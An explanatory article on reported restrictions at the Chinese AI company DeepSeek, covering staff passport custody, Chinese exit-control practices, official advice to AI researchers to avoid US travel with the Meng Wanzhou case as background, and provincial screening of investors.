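# Reported security restrictions on DeepSeek's staff, investors and outside contacts

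## What is DeepSeek, and how does China restrict the travel of sensitive people?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots. It is based in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, and is owned by High-Flyer, a hedge fund in the same city. In January 2025 it became world-famous within days. Two months later, news organisations citing anonymous sources reported that some of its researchers had handed in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. China had by then controlled the foreign travel of officials, state-company executives and some scientists for more than two decades, but DeepSeek was a private company and its researchers held no public post.

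### From hedge fund to AI laboratory

Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, co-founded High-Flyer, a fund that trades by algorithm, in 2015, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile published by Fidelity. By 2021 High-Flyer managed about 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) and had invested more than 1 billion yuan in computing clusters for AI, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*. In 2023 it spun off DeepSeek to do only AI research. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reported that DeepSeek had about 130 employees in March 2025, and High-Flyer some 200 more.

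DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) rated it comparable to o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model underneath R1, had cost about $6 million. Matthew Brazil's *DeepSeek’s Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (2025) compares that with an estimated $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The $6 million covers only training; industry estimates put DeepSeek's total spending on servers closer to $1.6 billion. Investors nevertheless concluded that AI might need fewer advanced chips than they had thought. US technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value, and the chipmaker Nvidia had its biggest one-day sell-off ever.

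The company publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download a trained model's numerical parameters and run it on their own machines. Liang has described openness as "like a cultural practice, rather than a business practice". As Brazil points out, however, DeepSeek had not released its training data or training code by mid-February 2025. Part of the knowledge of how to build R1's successor therefore stayed with the company and its staff.

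On the day R1 came out, Liang was in Beijing at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, heard opinions on the draft of the government's annual work report. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, covered the event, and the state television bulletin reproduced in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* names Liang among the participants. When the head of another AI company, MiniMax, attended the premier's symposium in January 2026, Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reported that Liang was the only earlier participant from an AI company.

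The date also shows that officials had noticed DeepSeek before the markets reacted to it, since the invitation must have gone out before R1 caused a stir. It is less clear how much earlier they noticed it. The Jamestown Foundation points out that the science ministry gave a High-Flyer company "high-tech enterprise" status in 2020 and again in 2023, but this is weak evidence of special favour because the foundation itself counted 13,191 such companies in Zhejiang in 2023.

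On 17 February, four weeks after the premier's symposium, Liang attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and private entrepreneurs. It was the first high-level symposium on the private economy since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). The guests included Ren Zhengfei of the telecoms company Huawei and Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD. The main state outlets named only some of the attendees, and The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* relied on a social-media account of the state-owned China Media Group to confirm Liang's attendance. Liang went to both events as a private businessman, and neither made DeepSeek a state body.

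### Five kinds of travel control

Chinese authorities and employers have several ways to restrict a person's travel abroad, and press reports often call all of them "bans" or "curbs". They differ a good deal in who imposes them and in the consequences of disobeying. From weakest to strongest, they are advice, reporting, approval, passport custody and the exit ban.

Travel advice is an official's recommendation, not a formal order, against making a trip. It can address a whole population or only a few people. Radio Free Asia's *China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff* (2024) recounts that in 2022 the National Immigration Administration called on citizens not to leave China unless absolutely necessary. The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* reports that in early 2025 the authorities told AI founders and researchers to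 avoid the United States. Ignoring advice breaks no rule, but the consequences depend on how much a person needs the goodwill of officials, and the head of a company in a sensitive industry probably needs a lot of it.

Under travel reporting, a person must tell the authorities about a planned trip but does not need their consent. Since 2003, senior officials and people who handle state secrets (information classified because its disclosure could harm national security or interests) have had to report foreign trips in advance, according to The New York Times' *No passports, no study abroad* (August 2025). The authorities pass their names to border officials. Public employees who hide what they must report risk a formal warning or a demerit under the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国公职人员政务处分法* (2020), the law on disciplining public employees. Some AI engineers in private companies have also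 had to report their trips "for some time", according to a Bloomberg story that ThePrint ran as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (May 2026). Bloomberg mentions no penalty for failing to report.

In the state sector, the employer makes the final decision on travel requests, and some employers are much stricter than others, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers* (2024). An official in a south-eastern province told the newspaper that she had asked to attend her son's graduation at Oxford and had already bought the tickets. Her employer refused, saying there was no precedent for approving such a request. A nurse in Zhejiang told The New York Times that she would need four layers of approval to go abroad, and had not tried. People who travel without consent can lose their jobs; one primary-school teacher in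 southern China found that warning in her contract. The 2020 law also punishes public employees who leave the country in breach of the rules, with a demerit in ordinary cases and demotion or removal from post in serious ones.

Under passport custody, the employer or an agency keeps employees' passports and releases them for approved trips, so employees have to apply to "borrow" their own passports. The Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics' *浙江财经大学关于因私出国登记备案人员因私护照集中保管的暂行规定* (2018), a set of rules on the central safekeeping of private passports, requires staff on a register to hand over their passports and their permits for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The Communist Party's personnel office at the university keeps middle managers' documents, and the human resources office keeps everyone else's. Travellers must give the documents back within seven days of an approved trip. Staff who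 refuse to hand them in face party or administrative discipline, and The New York Times found that handing passports back late could lead to a five-year travel ban.

Institutions that hold staff passports usually also report those staff to the exit-entry police. NingboTech University, in the same province, requires its personnel offices to send the police the names of registered staff at regular intervals, under its rules on travel documents, *浙大宁波理工学院登记备案人员因私出国（境）证件管理规定* (2021). Border officers can therefore spot a registered person who tries to leave without permission. The effect is close to an exit ban, although no state authority has made a decision about that person. Under the same rules, managers on contract who are foreign nationals, or whose personnel files are elsewhere, may keep their passports but still need permission to travel.

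An exit ban is a decision by a state authority that a named person may not leave China, and border officers enforce it. One ground for a ban in China's main law on exit and entry is that a citizen "may endanger national security or interests", a phrase that Human Rights Watch (2025) criticises as too vague to meet international standards. The campaign group Safeguard Defenders counted 15 laws that allow exit bans, five of them new or amended since 2018, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping* (2023). The group also found that cases mentioning exit bans in the Supreme Court's database rose eightfold between 2016 and 2020. That is a count of court cases, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are under a ban.

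Safeguard Defenders' *Trapped* (2023) describes exit bans used mainly against human rights defenders and their families, ethnic and religious groups, and foreign journalists. The Financial Times reported, in a story repeated by ThePrint, that the authorities also barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to the American company Meta. Manus had moved from China to Singapore before the investigation.

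### The state sector before DeepSeek

Song (2022) notes in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* that academic work on the subject is scarce, so this history comes mostly from journalists and from rules that institutions have posted online. In 1999, Beijing told local governments to tighten the rules on private trips by officials above the rank of director, to stop them from fleeing with stolen money or defecting. According to the South China Morning Post, the curbs spread quickly in 2014, during Xi's anti-corruption campaign, to important state financial institutions and to the leaders of state companies and universities. The next year, the police and the party's personnel department began a joint drive against officials who broke the travel rules.

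Scientists came under the same system. Bloomberg lists nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers among the people whose travel Beijing has restricted "for years", but gives no dates. The 2019 private travel rules of the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute (*中国测绘科学研究院因私出国（境）管理暂行办法*), normally allow staff on the police register one private trip a year and other staff two. Under these rules, employees with access to the most sensitive secrets are generally refused permission. The closest of these precedents to DeepSeek's field came in April 2023, when, according to Radio Free Asia, Wuhan University's computer science department told its faculty to hand over any passport within seven days of receiving it.

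The controls also spread to lower-ranking workers with little access to secrets. Radio Free Asia's *China Curbs Teachers' Overseas Travel, Recalls Passports 'Nationwide'* cited sources who said schoolteachers in the cities of Xiamen and Tai'an were ordered to surrender their passports in 2018. Ten current and former state workers told Reuters in 2023 that limits had widened since 2021, according to Asia Financial's *China Imposing Foreign Travel Limits on Bankers, State Workers*. Junior staff at China Construction Bank in Beijing and Shanghai could go abroad once a year, for at most 12 days. There is no public figure for how many people such rules cover. The South China Morning Post said only that they are among the 167 million people who work for non-private employers in China's cities.

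Dongshu Liu, a specialist on the Chinese civil service at City University of Hong Kong, told The New York Times that many of the restrictions probably had no clear central mandate, and that mid-level officials were trying to keep out of trouble. Enforcement also varies. The Zhejiang nurse said that nurses at other hospitals in her city still had their passports. So when a Chinese employer collects passports, that alone does not show whether the government told it to, and the same uncertainty applies to the DeepSeek report.

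### Why a private company was unusual

Before 2025, the employers known to hold their staff's passports were mostly state bodies. The authorities had gone much further in Xinjiang, where they confiscated all previously issued passports in 2016, according to Human Rights Watch, but that measure applied to a whole region rather than a profession. Elsewhere, travel controls had begun to reach people with looser ties to the state. A residential district in Hangzhou applied similar scrutiny to government contractors in 2022, and a media group in southern China with mixed state and private ownership began taking its journalists' passports in the spring of 2024. Extending such controls to DeepSeek, a company that belonged to a hedge fund, was a further step. In May 2026, Bloomberg still described the extension of travel restrictions to private firms as unusual, and added that the authorities were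 choosing people for their importance to the country, not only for their seniority or employer.

There was some precedent for choosing people that way. In 2018 the Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics already had members of government talent programmes on its register, along with everyone of associate-professor rank or above, whether or not they held a management post. But the university could cite instructions from the party's personnel department and the police, and it had a disciplinary system to enforce them. A private company is outside that chain of command. The 2020 law covers people who exercise public power, so it does not apply to an engineer at a private laboratory, although an engineer who belongs to the party is still subject to party discipline.

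The state also has less leverage over AI researchers than over public employees. The public employees who spoke to The New York Times all said they would not resign over their passports, and the nurse said her stable salary, about $27,000 a year, was worth the loss. An AI researcher whom other companies want to hire has less reason to give up a passport for a job. To keep that researcher in China, officials have to work through the company or use their powers at the border.

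## What was reported about DeepSeek staff and their passports?

According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, DeepSeek was the first private Chinese AI company whose staff were publicly reported to be surrendering their passports. Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported this in The Information, an American subscription technology news site, on 14 March 2025, less than eight weeks after the release of R1. The headline described DeepSeek as a national treasure, now closely guarded.

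### The ban on travelling "freely"

Osawa and Liu open with the claim that DeepSeek executives had barred some employees who research and develop AI models from traveling abroad freely. The Information attributes the claim to "three people familiar with the company", who could be employees, former employees, investors or business partners.

The claim is narrower than many of the headlines that followed. It concerns some of the people who build the models, and does not mention those who run the servers or sell the service. Being unable to travel "freely" could mean either a complete ban or a rule that people must ask first. Osawa and Liu date the measure to "recent weeks", which probably means February or early March. By then R1 had already shaken the stock market, and Liang Wenfeng had met Xi Jinping or was about to.

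In the next sentence, which is about investors, the reporters cite two other people and name the government of Zhejiang province instead. They were therefore willing to name officials when their sources did, but they attributed the travel rule to executives. This is some evidence that the staff heard about the rule from their own managers, though it doesn't show whether somebody had told the managers to impose it.

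### Who holds the passports, and why

Other outlets have relayed the passport claim. Kylie Robison of The Verge wrote in *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* that the company had taken the passports of "some key employees". NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, cites The Information for the claim that High-Flyer is holding the passports of key employees, especially those in research and development, so that they cannot leave the country without approval. Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) also names High-Flyer as the holder.

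If these accounts are right, DeepSeek's researchers were subject to two controls that Chinese universities also use, passport custody and travel approval. The universities publish their rules, so a lecturer in Zhejiang can look up which office keeps the passport and how soon it must be handed back after a trip. None of the accounts mentions a written rule at High-Flyer, and NDTV does not specify whose approval a DeepSeek researcher needs. The approval could come from Liang, which would make this a strict company policy, or from a government office, in which case High-Flyer would be doing little more than storing the passports.

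It may mean little that the passports are kept by the hedge fund rather than the laboratory, since a laboratory of about 130 people might well share its owner's personnel office. It would mean more if High-Flyer's traders had also handed in their passports, because they presumably know little about training language models. Firstpost writes that the passports belong to employees "including" people from research and development, which could cover traders, but no account describes traders handing theirs in.

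An employer that holds a researcher's passport can stop them from leaving on impulse, but they could still leave on a replacement passport unless the employer has also given their name to the police, as NingboTech University does. It is unknown whether High-Flyer also gave names to the police. The answer would be better evidence of how far the state was involved than the holding of passports is.

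The stated purpose, in the article's words as quoted by Robison, was to prevent leaks of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps to itself, such as an unpublished training method, and whose leak would harm the company, whereas a state secret is information that officials have classified. The words "could constitute" and "or even" suggest that nobody had classified DeepSeek's work at that point, and that whoever gave this reason was guessing how officials might see it later. Executives may have given staff this explanation, or the three sources may have been describing their own understanding of the rule.

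### What the accounts leave out

It is not known how many people were affected. "Some" of the model researchers must be fewer than the 130 or so people who worked at DeepSeek, but it could be five or eighty. More than a year later, The Next Web referred to "a handful of DeepSeek staff" without giving a source. The Decoder noted in March 2025 that the exact number was unclear and that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from DeepSeek's management or from the government.

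The rule also has no end date, so taking a job at DeepSeek means accepting limits on travel indefinitely. A rule that lasted only until the next model came out would be a more familiar kind of corporate secrecy. The accounts leave out what happens to the passport of someone who resigns, whether staff also had to surrender their permits for Hong Kong and Macau, as staff at the Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics did, and whether anyone objected.

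None of these accounts describes a DeepSeek employee being refused a trip. In the state sector, journalists did find such cases, including an official who could not attend her son's graduation, which show how an approval rule works in practice. The reporting on DeepSeek would fit a company that returns passports whenever staff want to travel, whether for a conference or a honeymoon, as well as one that never returns them.

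Some outlets supplied the missing detail of who gave the order. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* says the Chinese government confiscated the passports, and ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* says High-Flyer was "compelled" to store them. Both credit The Information, and neither cites a source of its own for this detail.

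### Three readings of who gave the order

At least three explanations fit the known facts, and each leads to different predictions. DeepSeek may have acted on its own to protect its business. Officials may have told it what to do and left the executives to announce it. Or the executives may have expected such an instruction and acted before it came ("anticipation" in the table).

| | Company precaution | Official instruction | Anticipation |
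|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a trip | Executives alone | Officials, or executives who apply official criteria | Executives, perhaps after sounding out officials |
| Which staff the rule covers | Those who know the most valuable methods | A category that officials define, much the same at several firms | A loosely drawn group, wide enough to be safe |
| What other laboratories do | Each goes its own way | They adopt similar rules at about the same time | The most exposed firms move first |
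| What happens when someone resigns | The passport goes back | Limits may outlast the job | The company would probably ask officials first |

DeepSeek had good commercial reasons to worry about leaks. It had published its models but not the code or data behind them, and R1 had made its researchers attractive to competitors. Holding passports is an odd way to prevent leaks, though, because it only addresses what might happen outside China. A researcher could take DeepSeek's methods to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, without leaving the country. A company that mainly feared poaching would start with confidentiality agreements and limits on joining competitors, which apply in China as well as abroad.

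DeepSeek could also have had its own fears about staff travelling to the United States. According to ForkLog, OpenAI urged the US government in March 2025 to ban DeepSeek's models, calling the lab "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". An engineer who landed in California might have faced awkward questions, including about chips, since the United States restricts the sale of advanced ones to China. The Information reported in December 2025, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on smuggled Nvidia chips. That report does not show what executives were thinking nine months earlier, but it makes a purely private motive for restricting travel easier to believe.

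The case for an official instruction is based mostly on timing. Two weeks before Osawa and Liu's article, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to The Korea Times, officials worried partly that experts abroad could divulge confidential information about China's progress, which is close to the reason given at DeepSeek. Zhejiang officials were also screening DeepSeek's investors in the same weeks, so they were already involved in the company's affairs.

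But the advice concerned trips to particular countries, and a researcher without a passport cannot go to other countries, such as Singapore, either. An instruction to collect passports, if one existed, therefore went well beyond the advice. Later reporting also makes a national order in early 2025 less likely. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that government agencies "have begun" to require official approval for trips by important AI staff at private companies, including DeepSeek. A second Bloomberg story, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA relayed in September 2026, dates these curbs to the start of that year. If officials were already approving trips at DeepSeek in March 2025, Bloomberg's sources put the start almost a year too late. An informal instruction from provincial or city officials, which a national system later replaced,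 would still fit both accounts.

DeepSeek could have collected the passports without being told to, in anticipation of what officials would want. Within a month of R1's release, Liang had attended meetings with the premier and the president, and that attention carried risks. ChinaTalk's *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek’s New Burdens* warned that the authorities might start to question Liang's loyalty to the Communist Party. They might also look again at a post in which his trading firm complained that the state blamed it for the market's volatility in 2024. Officials were suspicious of the finance industry, and DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund. A researcher who defected or talked too freely abroad would be a serious political problem for someone in Liang's position, and holding employees' passports would be an easy way to reduce that risk. Dongshu Liu described a similar motive among mid-level officials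 who restrict state workers mainly to keep out of trouble.

Of the three explanations, anticipation probably fits best, though only by a small margin. It explains why the reporters named executives, why the stated reason was state secrets that apparently nobody had classified, and why official approval seems to have come later. But a phone call from a provincial official would have left the same evidence, and the three sources might not have known about it. The explanations also overlap. A manager who collects passports after hearing an official wonder aloud about foreign travel has received something between a hint and an order. The Next Web likewise says that companies present the wider practice sometimes as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance, and that the line between the two is blurred.

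### DeepSeek's researchers after March 2025

One way to test the report is to check whether DeepSeek's people have travelled abroad. Before the report appeared, Liang had declined an invitation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily. He may have been busy, cautious or following advice.

A better test came in July 2025, when the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) met in Vienna. The ACL's annual meeting is one of the main conferences in language technology, and that year a best-paper award went to *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek and its university partners. The paper presents a faster form of attention, the step in which a language model weighs each piece of text against the pieces before it. The computation needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length.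 The new method compresses the text into a coarse summary, selects the most relevant blocks to process in detail, and keeps the most recent words in full. This is valuable knowledge for anyone who trains large models, and Liang is one of the paper's 15 authors.

The conference's online programme lists *Native Sparse Attention* as a poster in Vienna on 29 July, with slides and an automatic transcript, but does not show who presented it. Okonkwo writes in *DeepSeek's Next-Gen Tech Leaked Early; Liang Wenfeng Wins ACL2025 Best Paper Award* that the first author, Jingyang Yuan, presented the work at the conference. Yuan reportedly told the audience that the method could extend the text a model can work with to a million tokens (fragments of words) and would go into the company's next frontier model.

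Okonkwo is a weak witness, who describes reading the proceedings rather than attending and does not make clear whether Yuan spoke in person or by video. *ANOR* (2026), a paper on computer hardware for sparse attention, supports one detail of the account. Its reference list gives the full title of DeepSeek's V4 paper, which includes the phrase "Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence". If Yuan did announce this in Vienna, a DeepSeek author was discussing an unreleased model before a foreign audience four months after the company had reportedly taken passports to prevent leaks.

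Yuan may not have been an employee, however. *Native Sparse Attention*, first posted in February 2025, gives a Peking University contact address for Yuan and DeepSeek addresses for Liang and Wangding Zeng. A student or an intern would be expected to use a university address, though someone on the payroll could also use one. V4's author list in 2026 includes Yuan and at least three others from the award-winning paper. This shows that Yuan was still connected with the company but does not establish that Yuan had a contract.

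Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, counted 223 authors on DeepSeek's five main technical papers, about 90 more than the number of employees The Decoder reported. Some of them must have left the company, worked at partner institutions or been interns. High-Flyer is unlikely to hold all their passports, so a DeepSeek author's attendance at a foreign conference is weak evidence about the rule for employees.

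An employee's presence in Vienna would count against the idea that nobody could leave, but it would not contradict Osawa and Liu. They wrote that some researchers could not travel freely, and an employer might return a passport so that a researcher could collect a prize at a leading conference. If no employee came to present the poster, that would be just as ambiguous, since Chinese researchers miss European conferences for many reasons, including visas.

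The Stanford institute also found that more than half of the 223 authors had never left China to study or work. Without a passport, those researchers would seldom be cut off from a life in another country, but they would miss holidays, conferences and chances to interview for jobs abroad. Such losses rarely reach the news, which may partly explain why no DeepSeek researcher has publicly described being refused a trip. The Information's DeepSeek page lists nine later articles up to April 2026, mostly on chips, new models and fundraising, and none of their headlines concerns staff travel.

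## What were Chinese AI researchers told about trips to the United States?

On 28 February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised AI researchers to avoid the United States, citing "people familiar with the matter". Reuters asked the White House and China's State Council Information Office for comment and received no immediate reply, according to The Korea Times.

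### Advice with a duty to report

Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, gave the advice. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* lists these places only as examples, so officials elsewhere may have given it too. None of the accounts names a ministry, police department or party office, or describes a central instruction, though one would explain why officials in three places gave similar advice at about the same time.

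Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to improve China's security, including in AI, on the day the Journal's story appeared. Nover (2025), writing for the news site GZERO, links the advice to Xi's February meeting with business leaders, where he urged them to keep a "sense of national duty". Both events fit the advice, but neither can have started it, because one of the cases the Journal described dates from 2024, which was also before the release of R1.

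Officials gave the advice to AI founders and leading researchers, and to executives in other sensitive industries such as robotics. It covered trips to US allies such as France, Japan and Canada as well as to the United States, although most headlines mentioned only the US.

The accounts differ on how strongly officials discouraged the trips. Reuters wrote that the authorities were "instructing" people to avoid the United States, while The Asia Business Daily wrote that they "recommend" avoiding such trips "unless absolutely necessary". The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* describes explicit guidance but no formal ban. In all three accounts, the people concerned could still legally leave China.

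Those who did travel had to tell the authorities their plans before leaving and, on returning, brief officials on what they had done and whom they had met. This made the advice harder to ignore, because officials who had already advised against such trips learned of each one in advance and could object again. Travelers also had to judge whether a trip was "absolutely necessary", apparently without any published criteria.

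In at least one case, the pressure seems to have gone beyond advice. The unnamed founder of another major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. If "instructions" is the right word, the founder was in effect refused permission. Park (2026) reported in *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* that by May 2026 some of the industry's most prominent figures needed government approval to go abroad. The change may have felt small to people who already had to report their plans.

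### Liang Wenfeng and the Paris summit

The Journal's other example was Liang's reported refusal to attend the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. France is an American ally, so this was the kind of trip officials advised against.

Reports from before the summit show only that the organisers wanted Liang to come. On 4 February the French president's office said there were "talks" on hosting him (Rojas, 2025, *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*). Shortly before the opening, an Associated Press story in the Indian newspaper DT Next listed Liang among the people invited and said it was unclear whether he would attend. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025) reports his attendance in its headline, but its text mentions only an invitation. The Journal is probably right that he declined, since journalists in Paris would hardly have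 missed him two weeks after the market crash.

It is less clear why he declined. None of the accounts states that officials told him to, and he had other reasons to stay at home. He had given only two media interviews, both to the same Chinese outlet, according to the Reuters profile that Fidelity published. *Chinese AI Pioneer DeepSeek Opts for Closed-Door Sessions at 2025 GDC* (Liu, 2025) reported that DeepSeek took part in a developers' conference in Shanghai later in February but held only closed-door sessions with undisclosed guest lists. Fear of arrest by the United States would not explain such secrecy in Shanghai, so the company seems to have been avoiding publicity in general.

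Several other Chinese AI companies went to Paris, as did a government delegation under Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended side events there. Two start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed a set of safety commitments for developers of advanced models. Baidu and Lenovo joined a French-led alliance on AI and the environment. If officials were already discouraging trips to allied countries in early February, they made exceptions, perhaps because they considered a summit with a vice-premier present necessary. They may also have worried more about Liang than about the others. His absence is weak evidence of how the advice worked in practice.

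### Would staying at home prevent leaks or sales?

One reported fear was that AI experts would disclose confidential information while abroad. DeepSeek had made much of its work public, and Chinese state media were proud of it. China IP News' *AI Action Summit Opens in Paris* (2025), on the website of China's patent office, reported that the head of the French company Capgemini had praised the openness of DeepSeek's model. Officials presumably had no objection to what the company chose to publish, but they would have worried about unpublished information, such as failed experiments, how training data was prepared, plans for the next model and the number of chips the company had.

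A researcher can accidentally reveal some of this over dinner, such as a release date or a chip count. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together, is much harder to leak on a short trip. It leaves the country mainly when someone takes a job abroad. The Decoder also lists the worry that skilled people might move abroad for good, though a job offer could come from a video call as well as from a visit to California.

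Advice against travel would reduce unguarded conversations with foreigners, and the briefing afterwards might make travellers more careful about whom they met. But researchers could still talk to foreigners online, in countries that are not American allies, or in China itself. The Decoder noted that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said participants from around the world would be welcome at an AI summit in China that summer. The briefing also depends on travellers being honest, and a researcher who had sold secrets at a meeting would not mention it. The advice was therefore better suited to preventing careless leaks than deliberate ones.

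The Decoder also reports a fear that American companies would obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions or licensing agreements. The Korea Times, The Asia Business Daily and Nover describe the same Journal story but mention only disclosure and detention, so it is less certain that officials themselves cited acquisitions and licensing as a reason.

Travel advice would do little to prevent a sale. Founders can negotiate by video, their lawyers can travel for them, and a buyer can fly to Hangzhou. To stop a sale, a government needs power over the transaction or over the people who made it, as with the reported exit bans on Manus's co-founders.

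An American company can download DeepSeek's published models for free, so a buyer would want the team and the unreleased work. Talks about acquiring them might well begin with a founder's visit to California, and the travel advice could delay those talks. But a founder who is keen to sell has the most to gain from ignoring the advice.

### Detention and the case of Meng Wanzhou

Chinese authorities reportedly feared that the United States could detain an executive and use them as a bargaining chip in negotiations with China. They were thinking of the precedent of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei and daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei.

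Meng landed in Vancouver on 1 December 2018. Canadian border officers questioned her for three hours, and then police arrested her because the United States wanted her extradited for fraud. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, which was under US sanctions. Ten days after the arrest, President Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in the case if it would help secure a trade deal with China. That remark must have made the arrest look much more like a negotiating tactic to Chinese officials.

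China also detained two Canadians on 10 December 2018, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the consultant Michael Spavor. Prosecutors later charged them in connection with state secrets. The Chinese government denied that it was retaliating for Meng's arrest, but few people outside China believed the denial.

The case ended on 24 September 2021 with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges and later drop them if the defendant keeps to the terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution* lists the charges as bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit both. Meng admitted making untrue statements about Huawei's business in Iran but did not admit guilt. She did not have to help prosecutors any further, according to the South China Morning Post's *No crime and no punishment as Meng Wanzhou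 admits wrongdoing without guilt*.

Meng flew home that day, after almost three years on bail in Vancouver, and China released the two Canadians at the same time. Fortune's *Huawei executive resolves criminal charges with U.S* (2021) explained that the charges would be dismissed under the agreement in December 2022, four years after the arrest. A judge dismissed them as agreed.

Of the reported fears, detention fits the 2025 advice best, and Meng's case helps to explain why. The advice covered American allies, and police arrested Meng in Canada. It was also aimed largely at founders and executives, whose detention would put more pressure on Beijing than an engineer's. If officials had worried mainly about leaks, they would have had more reason to focus on the people who know the technical details, whatever their rank.

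Prosecutors had a specific accusation against Meng, about a bank and a sanctioned country, and working in a strategic industry is not a crime. For the head of an AI company, the most obvious risk was being accused of breaking American restrictions on chip sales to China, which can be a criminal offence. The later report that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia chips suggests that this risk was more than theoretical for Liang, although no account mentions an American investigation of him personally. Even a small chance of arrest may have been enough for officials to advise against travel, because Meng's arrest had damaged China's relations with two countries for almost three years and advising people to stay at home takes little effort.

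The protection is incomplete because some countries that are not American allies also extradite people to the United States. A founder who avoided Paris but went to one of those countries would still be at risk.

Americans have heard similar warnings about China. In October 2026 the State Department told travellers that they faced a "serious risk" of wrongful detention there (Talcott, 2026, *State Department warns travelers to China they risk “wrongful detention”*). Emma Zang, a fellow at the Asia Society, argues that tighter screening of visitors invites warnings from the other side, which then strengthen the case for more restrictions. She adds that unpredictable entry conditions may discourage early-career scholars. Some Chinese researchers may therefore have decided for themselves to skip American conferences, so a fall in visits would not prove that the official advice was working.

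### Why the passport report is a separate matter

The Journal reported advice from officials that left the final decision to the traveller, at least formally. Two weeks later, The Information reported that DeepSeek's executives had restricted their own staff. Either report could be true if the other were false, so the Journal's sources do not confirm The Information's story about passports.

The two reports do have Zhejiang in common. If officials there were advising AI executives in February, the managers of DeepSeek, the province's most famous AI company, very probably heard the advice and so knew what officials feared. That gives some support to the idea that they restricted their researchers' travel without waiting for an order. Officials clearly meant the advice for Liang too, but there is no report of whether he handed in his own passport.

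## Who may invest in DeepSeek or recruit from it?

In their March 2025 article for The Information, Osawa and Liu also reported that the government of Zhejiang province had begun to screen all potential investors in DeepSeek before they could meet the company's leaders in person. They attributed this to two people who were not among their sources for the travel rule.

The claim refers only to "the government" of the province, and no account identifies a department, a written rule or an investor whom officials turned away. The Decoder suggested that the measures were aimed at preventing data leaks and unauthorised acquisitions, which is a reasonable guess.

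Some retellings greatly expanded the claim. NDTV reported that the Chinese government now had a direct role in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. Osawa and Liu had described control over who could meet the company's leaders, and nobody was investing in DeepSeek in March 2025.

### Screening visitors at a company that wanted no money

Liang Wenfeng owned 84% of DeepSeek, and people with ties to High-Flyer owned the rest, according to Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence*. No outsider could buy the company unless Liang agreed to sell, so screening visitors did little to protect it from an unwanted takeover.

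The reported rule could still have been useful to officials in other ways. Investors ask about unpublished work, and a competitor or a foreign government could send someone posing as an investor. Officials who checked visitors would also learn early who was interested in DeepSeek, and could object before anyone had discussed terms. But the rule covered meetings in person, so an investor could still telephone or send an intermediary, and officials could not control what an approved visitor repeated afterwards.

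Liang himself was in no hurry to take investors' money. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tech.co, he had told associates he feared outsiders would interfere in DeepSeek's decisions. He was especially wary of investors linked to the government because he worried they would make Beijing appear to have influence over the company and its models. That appearance could drive away users abroad, where Italy, Australia and Taiwan had already imposed bans on its models. He also did not need the cash. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in 2023, when he was worried about American limits on chip sales.

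Screening would therefore have been little trouble for Liang, and he may even have welcomed an excuse to refuse meetings. But officials controlling access to him would have created the appearance of state influence that he wanted to avoid. They would presumably also have had fewer doubts than he did about state-linked funds.

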